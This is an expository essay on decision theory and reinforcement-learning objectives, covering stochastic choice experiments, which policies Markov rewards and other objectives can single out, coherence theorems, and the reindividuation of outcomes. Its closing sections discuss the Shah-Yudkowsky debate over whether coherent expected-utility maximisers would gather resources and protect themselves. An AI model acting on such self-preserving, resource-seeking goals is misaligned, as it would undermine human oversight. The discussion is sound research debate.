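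These results count against the idea that tastes drift slowly and people maximise whatever utility function they have at the time. Such a person would give the same answer three times in a row and would never pay for a coin flip. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they can't rule out a new shock to utility at every question, even between consecutive repetitions. Three answers are also too few to estimate the probabilities well. Someone who deliberately picks one lottery with probability 0.7 each time will give three identical answers 37% of the time.

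*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) attributes most inconsistency to noise in how people evaluate options, which matters more when the options are close in value. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in expected utility explained little of the pattern of inconsistency. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that Agranov and Ortoleva's design couldn't show this, because the lotteries differed in expected value by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones.

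In one of their new experiments, 103 people chose between two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, four times per pair at scattered intervals. Later they chose an explicit mixture for each pair, giving each lottery a probability of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. Participants chose a probability other than 0 or 1 in about a quarter of cases, and the mixture matched how often they had picked each lottery before in only 15% of those cases. Some mismatches are expected, since a person who aims for 3/4 with independent draws gets exactly three out of four only 42% of the time. But if people had been carrying out their preferred mixtures this way, about 41% of the cases should have matched.

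In another experiment, 221 people chose a coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost money, and 165 of them never paid for one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but they deny that we can infer a wish to randomise from inconsistent answers.

People randomise more in other experimental designs. In Agranov and Ortoleva's *Ranges of Randomization*, participants could choose a probability for each option in a list of questions, and most randomised in most questions. According to the 2022 survey, they randomised on average for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12 when the alternative was an even chance of $20 or nothing. The survey also reports that 14% of applicants in a German university admissions system submitted inconsistent rankings of universities when only one randomly chosen ranking would count.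 Early results suggest that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses, so a preference for mixtures may not be a stable trait.

### Playing against the worst case

Now suppose an opponent chooses heads or tails without seeing the result of the agent's draw. The agent gets 1/0.7 if both pick heads, 1/0.3 if both pick tails, and nothing otherwise. If the agent picks heads with probability p, its expected payoff is p/0.7 when the opponent picks heads and (1 − p)/0.3 when the opponent picks tails. The strategy guarantees the smaller of these two expected payoffs.

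| Probability of heads | Against heads | Against tails | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.7 both amounts are 1. Below 0.7 the first is less than 1, and above 0.7 the second is. So 70/30 is the only strategy that guarantees 1.

The construction works for every strategy σ in every finite decision problem, with or without perfect recall. The opponent names any history h that σ can produce, and the agent gets utility 1/P(h | σ) if h occurs and 0 otherwise. Under σ, the agent's expected utility is exactly 1 whichever history the opponent names. Under another strategy ρ, it is P(h | ρ)/P(h | σ). The average of these ratios, weighted by P(h | σ), is at most 1, so the smallest can equal 1 only if all of them do, which makes ρ outcome-equivalent to σ. For the umbrella agent with probabilities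 0.9 and 0.2, the utilities are 2.22 for (rain, take), 20 for (rain, leave), 10 for (shine, take) and 2.50 for (shine, leave). This objective singles out both pure and random strategies, but it needs a set of utility functions, one for each history that the opponent can name.

The agent here does not assign a fixed probability to the opponent's move. If it did, its expected utility would again be linear in p. Ranking the agent's own strategies by what they guarantee also violates independence, because heads and tails each guarantee 0 but their 70/30 mixture guarantees 1.

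The agent doesn't need a real opponent. If we treat the two columns as two utility functions, the agent judges each strategy by the lower of its two expected utilities, as Loseto and Lucia's agents do. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly show that their objective corresponds to a game in which an agent unsure of its own utilities plays against a hostile Nature.

### Games with a prescribed equilibrium

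The game in the table is the one Ann and Bob played earlier, with the payments divided by 2.1, so its only equilibrium has both players showing heads with probability 0.7. For any probabilities x and y strictly between 0 and 1, we can build a similar game whose only equilibrium has Ann showing heads with probability x and Bob with probability y. If both show heads, Ann gains 1/y and Bob loses 1/x. If both show tails, Ann gains 1/(1 − y) and Bob loses 1/(1 − x). Otherwise, neither gains or loses anything.

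If Ann showed heads with a probability above x, Bob would expect to lose more with heads than with tails, so he would always show tails. Ann would then do best to always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out a probability below x, so Ann must show heads with probability x. She is willing to mix only when Bob uses y, so the equilibrium is unique.

With x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, Ann gains 2 from either kind of match, so her utility function is symmetric between heads and tails. Bob's losses alone determine the 0.7.

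Victoria Kreps proved in 1974 that a pair of mixed strategies can be the unique equilibrium of some two-player game exactly when both players give positive probability to the same number of actions. A decision problem with one agent is a game in which the other player has only one action, so a unique optimum must also use only one action, which agrees with the linearity argument.

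## Rewards by step or by final state: strategies they cannot single out

The indicator utility function scores a whole history, so it can depend on everything the agent has done. Reinforcement learning usually uses a narrower kind of utility function, the Markov reward, which adds up a reward for each step. Each step's reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Markov rewards can make any memoryless pure strategy (one that fixes an action for each state regardless of what happened earlier) uniquely best, but they cannot single out even a simple strategy that needs memory, such as alternating between two actions. Utility functions that depend only on the final state are even more restrictive.

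### A plan that alternates

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) tries to make a memoryless plan optimal by giving a reward of 1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other. This can fail for the same reason as Shah's sum. In the earlier problem where the plan is to stop, stopping earns 1, but going on and then left twice also earns −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If there were a third left turn, going on would earn 2 and be better than stopping. The earlier penalties of −1 for each departure avoid this problem. For a memoryless plan, they are also Markov rewards, because they depend only on the state and the action.

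Now suppose that there is only one state, and that the agent chooses A or B at every step for ever. The plan is A, B, A, B and so on. Since the state never changes, a Markov reward can only pay some amount x for A and some amount y for B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

- always A: 10x
- always B: 10y
- alternating: about 5.26x + 4.74y

Alternating earns a weighted average of the totals from always choosing A and always choosing B. Always choosing A is therefore better if x is greater than y, and always choosing B is better if y is greater than x. Alternating is optimal only if x = y, and then every strategy is optimal. The indicator function for alternating does single it out, because that function depends on the whole history.

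Other plans that need memory fail in the same way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that some memoryless policy is always optimal, provided that every policy has a well-defined total. When the agent reaches a state, its past rewards are already fixed, so the best continuation depends only on the state. A plan that needs memory can therefore tie with the best memoryless policy but never beat it. The exception is a problem that stops after a fixed number of steps and whose state doesn't record how many are left, since the best action may depend on that number. This doesn't help the alternating plan, because the action with the higher reward is better at every step.

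One can restore the lost strategies by putting more into the state. If the state recorded the agent's last action, the alternating plan would be memoryless, and a penalty for repeating an action (and for starting with B) would single it out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) considers the extreme case, in which the reward can depend on the whole history. Any utility function defined on histories of every length is then a sum of step-by-step rewards, each equal to the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. But an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

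They also give a case in which a dislike of risk creates the need for memory. A fair coin flip sets the agent's first reward to 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It wants its total to have a high average and a low variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If one unit of variance outweighs 2 units of average reward, choosing the opposite is best. No Markov reward makes this strategy uniquely best unless the state records the first reward.

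### Choosing differently in two states

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer could convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards. They considered memoryless pure policies and three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while the others are not
- a partial ranking of policies
- a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length

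For each kind, they proved that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it.

In one of their examples, one policy is acceptable and another is not, though they differ only in a state that neither reaches. No utility function on histories could separate them either, since the two policies are outcome-equivalent. The other example does show a loss from restricting utility to Markov rewards. An agent alternates between a left state and a right state, whatever it does, and chooses A or B in each. AB is the policy that chooses A on the left and B on the right. The task is to choose differently in the two states, so AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not.

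Each policy's value is the sum of what it earns on the left and what it earns on the right. AB and BA together collect the left-hand earnings from both actions and the right-hand earnings from both actions, and so do AA and BB. Therefore

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

If AB and BA were each strictly better than both AA and BB, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. The same sum shows that if AB and BA are both optimal, so are AA and BB. It also rules out a reward that ranks the two-step histories "A, then B" and "B, then A" above "A, then A" and "B, then B", so this example proves the result for all three kinds of task. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities wouldn't help.

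A Markov reward can make either AB or BA uniquely best, but it cannot make both best while excluding AA and BB. A utility function on histories can, by assigning 1 to every history in which the agent always takes one action on the left and the other on the right. If a Markov reward gives AA, AB and BA equal value, it also gives BB that value. If those three policies only have to be better than BB, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B is enough.

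Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test for whether a Markov reward can express a given task. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so each requirement of the task becomes a linear equation or inequality, and a standard algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, the test only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. In experiments on small random environments, there were nearly always some randomly chosen sets that no Markov reward could express, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Even if Markov rewards can express a task in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

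### Several rewards with lower limits

Using more than one reward avoids the limits of a single total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) calls a policy acceptable if its total under each of several Markov rewards reaches the minimum set for that reward. For the two-state task, one reward gives 1 for B, the other gives −1 for B, and both give 0 for A. The minimum is 2 for the first total and −8 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in the left state, the totals are as follows.

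| Policy | First total (at least 2) | Second total (at least −8) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | no |
| AB | 4.74 | −4.74 | yes |
| BA | 5.26 | −5.26 | yes |
| BB | 10 | −10 | no |

The two limits require the agent to choose B sometimes but not too often. Miura proves that enough rewards can mark out any set of memoryless pure policies, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. This never requires more rewards than there are policies to reject. If one plots each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, the pure policies are corners of the resulting shape. A flat cut can remove any one corner without removing the others, and each cut corresponds to setting a minimum for one reward.

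This guarantee doesn't cover random policies, because they don't lie at corners. An agent that tosses a fair coin in both states has totals halfway between those of AB and BA. It therefore meets every minimum that both of them meet, so no set of rewards, however large, can rule out this agent while allowing both AB and BA.

These limits also violate the independence axiom. An agent that draws AA or BB with equal probability before it starts has average totals of 5 and −5, which meet both limits. This mixture of two unacceptable policies is then as good as AB, although independence requires it to be worse. Bowling and colleagues make the same objection to constrained objectives in general and show that such objectives can also violate continuity.

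### Axioms that force utility into these forms

Markov rewards correspond to a restriction on preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, applied to lotteries over histories, allow any utility function on histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one condition at a time and derive the form the utility function must then take. The weakest condition they add is memorylessness, which requires that how two possible futures from the same state compare does not depend on what came before.

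The proof uses the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Under memorylessness, the agent ranks lotteries over the futures that could follow a step t in the same way whether or not t has come first. For any such future h, the utility of "t, then h" and the utility of h therefore represent the same preferences, so they can differ only in scale and zero point. Calling the change of zero point r(t) and the change of scale m(t) gives the second row of the table.

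| Condition added | Utility of step t followed by history h |
|---|---|
| None | any number |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × u(h), with m(t) > 0 |
| Bowling and colleagues' temporal indifference | r(t) + γ(t) × u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

Additivity implies that the agent can improve one part of a history without regard to the rest. Path-obliviousness goes further and makes the route irrelevant. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that only the result matters in chess and freestyle swimming, while in gymnastics and diving it also matters how the athlete performs.

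Bowling and colleagues give a different explanation for each of the 2021 examples. Preferring one of two policies that differ only in an unreachable state conflicts with their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the distributions over histories that the policies produce. Wanting to choose differently in two states conflicts with temporal indifference. After A on the left, B is better than A on the right, but after B on the left, A is better. According to the third row of the table, an earlier step can shrink the difference in utility between two futures but not reverse its sign. The alternating plan breaks the same rule. Continuing with "B, A, B, …" is better than continuing with "A, B, A, …" after A but worse after "A, B", although the state is the same.

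Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar form by a different route. He adds three axioms to the usual four:

- Policies that produce the same process from a given state are equally good there.
- The agent's ranking of later plans doesn't change once it has taken the first step.
- What happens in the far future matters less and less.

The resulting discount factor depends on the state and the action. It can exceed 1 for some steps, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

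Pitis illustrates the need for a variable discount factor with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. It can jump down from the high path to the middle one and from there to the low one, but it can't climb back. He gives staying on the low, middle and high paths utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and also assigns utilities to routes that include jumps. These utilities satisfy all seven axioms, but no fixed discount factor reproduces them all. When he fits rewards to the utilities of the high path and the routes with jumps, the low path gets −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order.

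A variable discount factor matters less if the goal is only to single out an optimal policy. In a problem without a fixed last step, some memoryless policy is still optimal when the factor varies, and ordinary rewards with a fixed factor can already make any memoryless pure policy uniquely best. A variable factor changes how utility ranks the other policies. Pitis similarly proves that a problem with a fixed factor can match the true utility of the optimal policy, though not necessarily that of worse ones.

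### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Many kinds of objective lie between Markov rewards and an arbitrary ranking of strategies. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them by which rankings of memoryless policies, including random ones, each can produce. It settles the comparison for every pair. The table lists six of the 17, each with a ranking it can't produce.

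| Objective | What it measures | A ranking it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | discounted sum of step rewards | choosing differently in two states above choosing alike |
| Reward machines | the same, with a finite memory of past events | a faultless policy first, all policies that ever risk a mistake tied below it |
| Long-run average reward | average reward per step | one that depends on the first few steps alone |
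| Linear temporal logic | probability that a formula about the history is true | three pure policies in strict order, in a problem without chance |
| Any utility function on histories | expected utility | a 50% chance of some history is enough, and more is no better |
| Any function of the outcome distribution | the distribution itself | one that separates policies differing only in unreachable states |

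A reward machine with two memory states, "A is due" and "B is due", can single out the alternating plan. A formula of linear temporal logic describes a course of events with words such as "next", "always" and "until". It is either true or false of each history, so it acts as a utility function whose only values are 1 and 0. The formula "always follow the plan" gives 1 to perfect compliance and 0 to an agent with even a small fixed chance of a mistake each day, as the indicator function does in an endless problem. Markov rewards and reward machines can't produce this jump from 1 to 0, because a small change in a policy changes its discounted total only a little.

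Arbitrary utility functions on histories can produce every ranking available to the first four objectives in the table. They are also equivalent to an objective that looks much simpler, which applies an arbitrary function to each history's total Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues choose the rewards so that no two histories have the same total. In the problem with one state, we could give a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B and use a discount factor of 1/10. The digits of the total then record the history, and alternating from A gives 0.101010…. A function that maps this number to 1 and every other number to 0 singles out the alternating plan. The equivalence has little practical use, since computers store numbers with limited precision and the function may be arbitrarily irregular.

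No utility function on histories can express the threshold in the fifth row, because expected utility is linear in the probability of heads, so it can't rise until that probability reaches 0.5 and then stay level. Applying a function after taking the expectation, instead of before, can express the threshold. Utility functions on histories also can't reproduce some objectives that reward randomness, such as the entropy bonus.

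Some rankings of policies cannot be produced by any utility function on histories. If only finitely many histories are possible and preferences between policies depend only on their outcome distributions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that any such ranking violates continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder whether going beyond utility functions on histories gains much. That depends on whether one accepts the axioms, since a designer might reasonably want a 50% chance of some outcome and not care whether the chance is higher.

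The negative results also hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive ones don't. For example, functions of how often a policy makes each move can reproduce every ranking of memoryless policies that a reward machine gives, but this fails for policies with memory. Suppose one agent tosses a fair coin once to choose A or B and repeats that move forever, while another tosses the coin at every step. Both make each move equally often on average, but a reward machine that rewards switching ranks the second agent higher.

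### Utility on final states only

Suppose now that utility depends only on the final state. There are no chance moves, the number of steps is fixed, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or move to any other state. If always staying put is optimal from every starting state, all final states must have the same utility.

To prove this, take any two states X and Y, with utilities v(X) and v(Y). An agent that starts in X and stays there ends with v(X), but it could have moved to Y and ended with v(Y), so staying is optimal only if v(X) ≥ v(Y). The same argument for an agent that starts in Y gives v(Y) ≥ v(X), so the two utilities are equal. Since X and Y were arbitrary, all states have the same utility, and then every strategy is optimal. A Markov reward of 0 for staying and −1 for moving would single out the strategy of always staying.

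Fixing the starting state helps only partly. If the agent always starts in X, assigning a utility of 1 to ending in X and 0 to ending anywhere else makes staying put optimal. But if there are two or more steps, staying put isn't the only optimal strategy, because the agent could visit Y and return to X by the end, and utility on final states can't distinguish two routes to the same state.

The argument extends to problems where the agent can't reach every state in one step. A strategy is optimal from every state and time only if, whenever it moves to one state but could have moved to another, the final state it reaches from the first is worth at least as much as the one it would reach from the second. If at the last step it moves to X from one state and to Y from another, although both were available each time, then X and Y must be equally good. If it also chooses X over Z and never chooses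 Z over anything, Z can be worth less. The strategy is then optimal when X and Y are worth 1 and Z is worth 0.

More generally, we can draw an arrow from each final state to any other that must be worth at least as much for the strategy to be optimal. States on a common loop of arrows must have equal utility. If such loops connect all the final states, only constant utilities make the strategy optimal. Otherwise, we can treat each connected group as one item. The remaining arrows contain no loops, so we can number the groups so that each arrow points to a higher number. Using these numbers as utilities makes the strategy optimal without making all the final states equal.

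### When only a ranking of outcomes is given

One could assume even less and specify only a ranking of outcomes. Without utilities or probabilities, the natural test is dominance. One strategy dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems* examines whether every undominated strategy maximises expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the ranking.

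The answer is no when there are infinitely many hidden states. Suppose the world contains a hidden whole number. The agent may refuse to play, or it may name a number by pressing a button that many times and then stopping. It loses if it names the hidden number and wins otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing. Naming a number never dominates refusing, because each number loses in one state.

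But refusing never maximises expected utility. Let G be the utility gained by winning and L the utility lost by losing, both compared with refusing. Naming a number with probability q of being the hidden one changes expected utility by

(1 − q)G − qL

which is positive when q is less than G/(G + L). If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, q must be below 1/1,000,001. At most 1,000,001 numbers can have a probability that high or higher, and there are infinitely many numbers, so some bet is better than refusing. The same reasoning works for any G and L.

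With finitely many possible hidden numbers, refusing can be optimal. If there are ten equally likely numbers, every bet loses with probability 1/10, so refusing is the only optimal choice when L exceeds 9G. The counterexample therefore needs bets whose risk can be made as small as one likes.

A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* objects that an agent that turns down every bet, however good the odds, seems to be doing something wrong even if nothing dominates it. The post's author replies that one can't assume there are odds, since the theorem was supposed to show that a sensible agent acts as if it had probabilities. According to the post, the complete class theorem, a standard result in statistics, gives a positive answer for games in which only the first action matters. The post leaves open games with a fixed limit on the number of turns. The number game has no such limit,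 because the agent may press the button as often as it likes before stopping.

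## The twitching robot: does the representation say anything about an agent?

A robot could lie on the ground and twitch in a fixed pattern, achieving nothing and doing nothing to keep itself working. Its behaviour would still be uniquely optimal under its indicator utility function, which rewards exactly those twitches. So we can't conclude that a machine pursues goals just because it maximises the expected value of some utility function over histories. We need a further premise about the machine or the utility function.

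### Shah's argument

Rohin Shah used the robot in 2018 to criticise an argument he found in the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility, some other strategy would never do worse than the agent's own and would sometimes do better. A very intelligent agent would correct any such mistake that humans could notice, so to us it would look like an expected-utility maximiser. The conclusion is that such maximisers are dangerous, because they gather resources and protect themselves to reach their goals.

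Shah rejects the last step. Besides the robot, he describes an agent that always takes the option labelled "A", and one that follows a randomly generated rule. Each maximises some utility function and nobody can exploit it, yet none of them seems to have a goal. Shah also argues that in a world without chance, the axioms would require little more than that histories be ranked without cycles, and it is hard to see how a ranking could make an agent dangerous. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but argues that the issue is more complex than he suggested.

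A robot that twitches differs from one that tries to twitch as much as possible. Suppose the battery lasts for three steps, but the robot could spend the first step plugging itself in and then twitch ten times. A robot that maximises the number of twitches would plug itself in. But the indicator function of "twitch at every step" gives 1 to twitching until the battery dies and 0 to plugging in first.

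The example also changes if a random number generator drives the motors, as some readers of Shah's post assumed. After the robot has moved, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the sequence of twitches that occurred and 0 to every other. But the robot was unlikely to produce that sequence, and a fixed plan would have produced it for certain, so the robot did not maximise the expected value of this function. Shah's conclusion still holds, because a constant utility function makes the random robot optimal. But by the linearity argument, no utility function makes it uniquely optimal.

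### Maurice's holidays

Philosophers had already met this problem when they asked what the axioms require of people. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But when he has to choose between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering. His preferences seem to form a cycle, which transitivity forbids.

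Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly. If we count "home, having turned down Rome" and "home, having turned down the mountains" as different outcomes, his ranking has no cycle. From best to worst, it is home having turned down Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home having turned down the mountains.

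But the same move works for anyone. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, who only wants a high return on his investments. Yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of some shares when he sees them next to certain others. Herb seems irrational, but once we distinguish "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", he too has a ranking without cycles. If we may always split outcomes like this, no preferences violate transitivity.

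A utility function on histories splits outcomes automatically. In a fixed decision problem, a history shows which decision points the agent passed through, and therefore which options it turned down. So the two kinds of staying at home belong to different histories.

Dreier (1996) argues in *Rational preference* that someone who picks X over Y, later Y over Z, and later still Z over X has not revealed a cycle through this behaviour. The Y they turned down first differs from the Y they chose later, at least in when it was available. Dreier nevertheless hopes that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, so he looks for a way to give the axioms some content.

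### Which axioms lose their force

Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that if histories are treated as outcomes, two different actions at the same decision point can never lead to the same outcome, because a history records what the agent did. The lotteries that the actions produce therefore have no outcome in common.

This matters for independence, which concerns mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery. If the available lotteries never overlap, the agent never faces a choice between two such mixtures. Hibbard infers that violating independence would not prevent the agent from deciding. Violating continuity wouldn't either, because the agent needs to find the best action, not a probability that would make it indifferent. But an agent with incomplete preferences may be unable to compare two actions, and an agent with cyclical preferences may find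 that no action is best.

Independence and continuity don't restrict how an agent can rank a finite set of actions at one decision point. For any ranking, we can number the actions from worst to best, giving tied actions the same number, and set the utility of each history to the number of the action it contains. Each action's expected utility is then its number, whatever the probabilities.

If outcomes are whole histories, a utility function can fit even Allais's pair of choices. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Suppose nothing has utility 0 and one million has utility 1. The first preference then requires the utility of five million to be below 1.1, and the second requires it to be above 1.1.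 With histories as outcomes, we can give five million a utility of 1.5 and "nothing, after turning down a certain million" a utility of −10. The first gamble is then worth 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.10 = 0.94, which is less than the 1 for the certain million. In the second choice, the chance of five million is worth 0.15, which is more than the 0.11 for the chance of one million.

Independence constrains an agent's preferences again when the options share histories, as whole plans often do. In the umbrella problem, "only in rain" and "always" share the history in which it rains and the agent takes the umbrella. Under any utility function on histories, the expected utilities of "only in rain" and "only in sunshine" have the same sum as those of "always" and "never". An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore can't rank "only in rain" and "only in sunshine" both above "always" and "never". But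 any of the four plans can come first, so we would need the agent's whole ranking to detect a violation.

Changing the probabilities can also expose a violation. Suppose the agent must decide whether to take the umbrella before it sees the weather. The advantage of taking it is a linear function of the chance of rain, so an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer to take it at 20%, leave it at 50% and take it again at 80%. Hibbard acknowledges that agents who violate independence or continuity may change their decisions in unintuitive ways when probabilities change. But if the history also records the forecast, the three decisions lead to different histories, so some utility function fits even this pattern.

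Hibbard argues that completeness and transitivity are enough if we derive preferences between lotteries from a ranking of histories. Any complete and transitive ranking of countably many histories has a utility function, and ranking lotteries by its expected value satisfies the other two axioms. But the ranking doesn't determine which utility function to use. Suppose there are three histories, and the worst has utility 0 and the best has 10. The middle one could have 1 or 9. An even gamble between the best and worst is better than the middle history in the first case and worse in the second.

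### Broome's remedy and its critics

Broome proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between them when the difference gives no reason for a preference. Maurice's distinction is legitimate if cowardice makes staying at home worse, but Herb's is illegitimate if all that should matter about an investment is its return.

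The rule also applies to the robot. If nobody could have a reason to care whether it twitches left or right, then histories that differ only in those twitches count as one outcome. The indicator function breaks the rule because it gives these histories different utilities. Under the utility functions the rule allows, the robot's pattern does no better than any other pattern of twitches.

Under Broome's rule, some preferences are irrational on their own. Followers of David Hume deny this and hold that reason forbids only inconsistent combinations of preferences. Broome concludes that they must either give up this view or allow any pattern of choices.

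Filipović objects that the rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice goes mountaineering because he would otherwise stay at home, watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we need to know whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly, which the rule was supposed to determine. And if feeling silly counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred of certain pairs of shares shouldn't count too.

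Dreier lets people prefer what they like but tests the split outcomes further. For his preferences to be transitive, Maurice must prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. He could never face that choice, since the alternative to home in that outcome was Rome, so he has to imagine it. If his imagined preferences don't complete the ranking, his preferences really are intransitive.

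Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies with the example of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for a different reason. She likes mountaineering more than being at home and Rome more than mountaineering, but Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer any kind of home to mountaineering, so she fails the test although her choices make sense. She would pass if we split Rome instead of home, so the test can be repaired. But as Mamou points out, people would then have to check every preference that might depend on the alternatives. Filipović has the opposite worry, that Herb can easily have the imagined preferences as well and would then pass.

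Mamou answers that the axioms of decision theory apply only once we have a description containing everything that matters to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate. This stops people from redescribing their choices afterwards to excuse a mistake, but it doesn't rule out Herb's description, because he cared about the pairings all along.

Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely, as things a person can choose and exchange whatever else is on offer. The money pump, the best-known defence of transitivity, depends on such descriptions. In a money pump, someone pays a little for each of a series of exchanges and ends up with what they started with. Maurice would pay to swap mountaineering for Rome, and then Rome for home. If he were then offered mountaineering, staying at home would be cowardly, so he would pay to go. He would lose money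 even though his preferences are transitive when outcomes are described finely.

Broome considers this unfair to Maurice, like stealing someone's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer changes what staying at home means. Filipović replies that the trader has no secret knowledge and only makes offers that Maurice accepts. If transitive preferences don't protect Maurice from such a trader, then money pumps can't justify transitivity for finely described outcomes. They can justify transitivity for coarsely described outcomes, but then Maurice's reasonable preferences violate it. Filipović accepts this and gives up transitivity as a universal requirement. For example, someone who takes the first acceptable offer can have cyclical preferences without trading in a cycle.

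### Restating moral theories

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about whether every moral theory is a form of consequentialism, the view that we should bring about the best outcomes. Douglas Portmore and others have used a general method for restating a theory in this form, which counts anything relevant to whether an act is right, according to the theory, as relevant to how good the outcome is. For example, if lying is wrong, then histories in which one lies are worse.

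Simple versions of the recipe fail. Suppose a theory forbids you to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If we rank outcomes by how few promises are broken, you should break yours. To match the theory, we have to give each person a separate ranking in which their own broken promises count most. The theory may also forbid you to break one promise today to stop yourself from breaking two later. We can match that by giving earlier steps more weight, as the step-weighted utility function does.

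If the recipe always worked, calling a theory consequentialist would give us no information about it. Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that it doesn't always work if consequentialism has a definite meaning. Brown requires one ranking of outcomes for everybody, which excludes the theory about promises. A consequentialist theory also can't allow moral dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, because among finitely many outcomes there is always one at least as good as the others. Like limits on utility functions, these restrictions make the representation informative because some theories no longer have one.

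Hibbard applies the recipe to machines that must follow rules. When every action breaks some rule, a utility function based on the number and severity of the violations can still be used to choose an action. But the original rules may not specify how serious each violation is, in which case the utility function adds to the theory instead of restating it. Even a restatement that gives all the right verdicts may give the wrong reasons for them. Someone who keeps a promise because they made it doesn't need to think that keeping it makes the world better.

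### Selection for results

Yudkowsky later answered Shah with an argument about training, in the thread under his post, when the objection was coming up again on Twitter. Suppose a system will pay a penny to swap bananas for apples, another to swap cherries for bananas, and another to swap apples for cherries. It loses three cents each time it completes the circle. If training grades later results, it penalises strategies that go round in circles, and natural selection does the same to animals. Even if the system valued the sequence of trades for its own sake, training would remove that preference. Yudkowsky concludes that Shah's objection misses the point, since training does not produce utility functions that reward going in circles.

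This is a good reason to expect trained systems not to behave like the twitching robot, but it depends on training that grades results. If trainers rewarded a prescribed pattern of twitches, training would produce the robot. Selection also doesn't pick out a single utility function, because the same plan is optimal under every function in a cone in the training environment, and different plans may be optimal under those functions elsewhere.

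Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the case for danger has to show first that the agent cares about outcomes, and then that a very competent agent that cares about outcomes would be dangerous. According to Byrnes, Shah's point is that the second part isn't enough. Byrnes considers Yudkowsky's remarks about training a valid argument for the first part, especially since developers now train models with rewards for results that a computer can check. Byrnes strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and Byrnes thinks the possibility of exceptions matters for making such systems safe.

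Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" is the best available name for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about selection. Byrnes answered that people have always used the term more narrowly, for the claim that agents who steer effectively towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. A forecast of what AI developers will do is a different kind of claim. Byrnes also described a play stock market for teenagers who want prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care about their play money. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The other participant replied that those players would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people with consistent strategies. That reply is right if some players do want money, and it again relies on selection by results.

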